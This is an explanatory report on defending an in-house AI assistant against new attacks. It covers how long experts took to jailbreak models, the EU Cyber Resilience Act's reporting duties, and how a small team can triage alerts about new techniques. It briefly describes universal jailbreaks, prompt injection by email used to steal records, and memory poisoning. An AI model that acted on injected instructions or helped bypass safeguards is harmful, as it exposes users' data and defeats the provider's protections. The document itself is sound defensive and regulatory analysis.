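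In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute compared how long its expert testers took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. They needed about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly a fortyfold increase. They still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

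This is progress, but seven hours is only one working day, so an expert could start after one of Marlow's Monday meetings and finish well before the next. The comparison covers only one narrow kind of misuse and two models, which are now at least a year old. Newer safeguards may take longer to break, since one of Anthropic's classifiers took 100 hours. Marlow can't repair a provider's safeguards, but it can send its harder questions to the other provider while the first one works on a fix.

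### The EU's 24-hour duty

Since 11 September 2026, as planned, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting in their products. Most of the Act's other requirements take effect on 11 December 2027.

The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, wherever the manufacturer is based. The clock starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines:

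- Within 24 hours, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
- Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends general information and an initial assessment.
- Within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available, it sends a final report.

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents affecting a product's security. The first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month of the second notification. Manufacturers send all reports through one online platform, which passes them to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and normally to ENISA. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to *AI in every product* by the law firm CMS.

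A flaw counts as exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in somebody's system without permission. According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA*, a manufacturer doesn't have to report a flaw that an ethical hacker finds through a bug bounty if no attacker has used it. EchoLeak would probably not have counted as exploited, since researchers found it and Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

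The duty also applies to products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *CRA reporting obligations*. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for past attacks, but a customer complaint or press report can start the time limit for reporting.

### Whether AI libraries are covered

On 27 July 2026, the Commission adopted non-binding guidance on the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Act covers software that users download or install, but normally not software they only access remotely. Marlow's assistant is outside the Act because Marlow built it for its own staff and doesn't sell it. The two commercial models it contacts over the internet are probably outside too.

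That would change if Marlow sold an app containing the assistant to customers in the EU. CMS considers a business to be a manufacturer if it builds an AI model into its own product and sells that product under its own name. It makes little difference whether the model is a downloaded file or a commercial service. The parts of the app that ran on Marlow's own servers could also count as part of the product if the app needed them to perform one of its functions.

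A library maker's duties depend mainly on whether it charges for the library. Orrick reports that the manufacturer's duties normally don't cover free open-source software, even when its maker sells support separately. A company that offers both a paid and a free version is the manufacturer of the paid one and has the lighter duties of an "open-source steward" for the free one. LiteLLM, which sells an enterprise licence, seems to fit this description. Stewards don't have to report until 11 December 2027.

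If attackers exploit a flaw in a free library such as vLLM through a product that contains it, the product's manufacturer has to report the flaw. The manufacturer doesn't have to report a flaw that can't be exploited in its product, for instance because the product never calls the vulnerable code, but it must still tell the library's maintainers.

### Whether a guardrail bypass counts

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition is broad enough to include weaknesses in a model's behaviour, and it has no exception for imperfect detection like the one in the CVE rules. If a criminal used a prompt injection in an email to steal records through an installed assistant, the incident would seem reportable. The case for reporting a jailbreak that makes a chatbot give its own user forbidden advice is much weaker, because nobody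 has necessarily broken into a system without its owner's permission.

The Commission has not yet settled the point. CMS warns that indirect prompt injection can lead to data theft and unwanted tool calls, but doesn't claim that every guardrail bypass is reportable. Forkast, a news site, argues that the Act leaves a gap because it regulates products and has no framework for the behaviour of the agents inside them. This criticism is overstated for attacks that steal data, but reasonable for other harmful behaviour. According to Orrick, the Commission may publish guidance on how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act.

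ENISA plans to let anyone voluntarily submit vulnerabilities, threats and near misses through the reporting platform, which could give researchers an official place to report a guardrail flaw that no criminal has used. In October 2026, this option wasn't available, and ENISA directed people who aren't manufacturers to their national CSIRT.

The reporting duty is unlikely to warn Marlow quickly. A manufacturer has up to a day after learning of an attack to send the first report to authorities, and the CSIRT can delay sharing it in exceptional cases. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, and a CSIRT may do so if the manufacturer is slow. Those notices belong among Marlow's sources, but they would come too late for attacks as brief as the two on LiteLLM.

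The Act could have more influence on testing from December 2027. Orrick notes that manufacturers will have to test their products regularly and can't just repeat the same tests. They will have to check whether new threats call for new ones, which is the purpose of Marlow's weekly meeting.

### More alerts than a small team can test

Critics object that a routine like this would overwhelm a small team. Vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 come to over 2,000 a week, not counting papers, blog posts and threat reports, and three people can't examine even a tenth of that.

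Supporters reply that software can filter out most of the week's reported flaws by component, and for libraries this is largely right. A flaw in a product that Marlow doesn't run needs no meeting or written decision. If 12 of the week's flaws match Marlow's inventory and half of those are in code that never runs, an engineer has six to consider.

Responding to new attacks in time depends on an accurate inventory. Doc McConnell of Finite State, which sells software for this work, told The IT Nerd that many companies lack one (*In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates*, 2026). For them, the hard part of the EU's 24-hour reporting duty is finding out whether a flaw is in their products. Without an inventory, a team has to either investigate every alert or guess.

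Discarding attacks by component works less well when they target model behaviour. Marlow can ignore attacks that need image or voice input, but nearly every prompt injection applies to an assistant that reads text from strangers. Suppose the tester finds 40 new techniques in a month. The component check removes 22, and another 12 are new wordings of attacks already in the test set. If each of the remaining six takes half a day to turn into a test, the tester needs three days a month. If Marlow had no list of known techniques and tested all 18 that passed the component check, the tester would need nine days.

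The team can reduce the work further by asking what the attack could reach. An injection that can only make the assistant draft a rude reply can wait, since a clerk reads every draft. Removing a permission can also block many techniques at once. If the assistant can't write to its memory, for example, the team only has to add a line to the record for most new ways of planting memories.

A discarded item that was irrelevant in May may matter in October because somebody has switched on a feature, and people seldom reread old alerts. The inventory should therefore link each discarded technique to the missing component and reopen it automatically if that component is added. Marlow should also re-examine 20 randomly chosen discarded items every quarter. If two of them turn out to have mattered, the filter is probably too aggressive.

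### Data on who notices first

To find out whether defenders respond in time, researchers would need three dates for each technique: its first public description, its first use against real users, and the day a typical company had a working defence. They could begin with the ATLAS techniques labelled "realized" and search old emails, web archives and server logs for unreported earlier uses. Memory poisoning would be one entry, with a delay of 19 to 21 months unless the search found an earlier attempt. A hundred entries would show whether that delay was unusual. They should also include attacks that became public only after victims discovered them, because counting only techniques that researchers demonstrated first would make defenders seem better prepared than they are.

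Manufacturers' reports under the Cyber Resilience Act could supply some of the dates. ENISA's first report on trends, due by September 2028, could show how long attackers had been exploiting each flaw before the manufacturer knew, and could list attacks on model behaviour separately from faults in code.

Companies can measure their own response times much sooner. Someone outside Marlow's security team could plant a realistic but harmless warning in one of the team's usual sources, then record how long the team took to notice it, decide what to do and finish the work. If Marlow took 12 days to produce a working test, that would have been fast enough for memory poisoning, with time to spare. But if the researchers' data showed that a quarter of new techniques reached attackers within a week, Marlow would need to read its sources more often or give the assistant fewer permissions.
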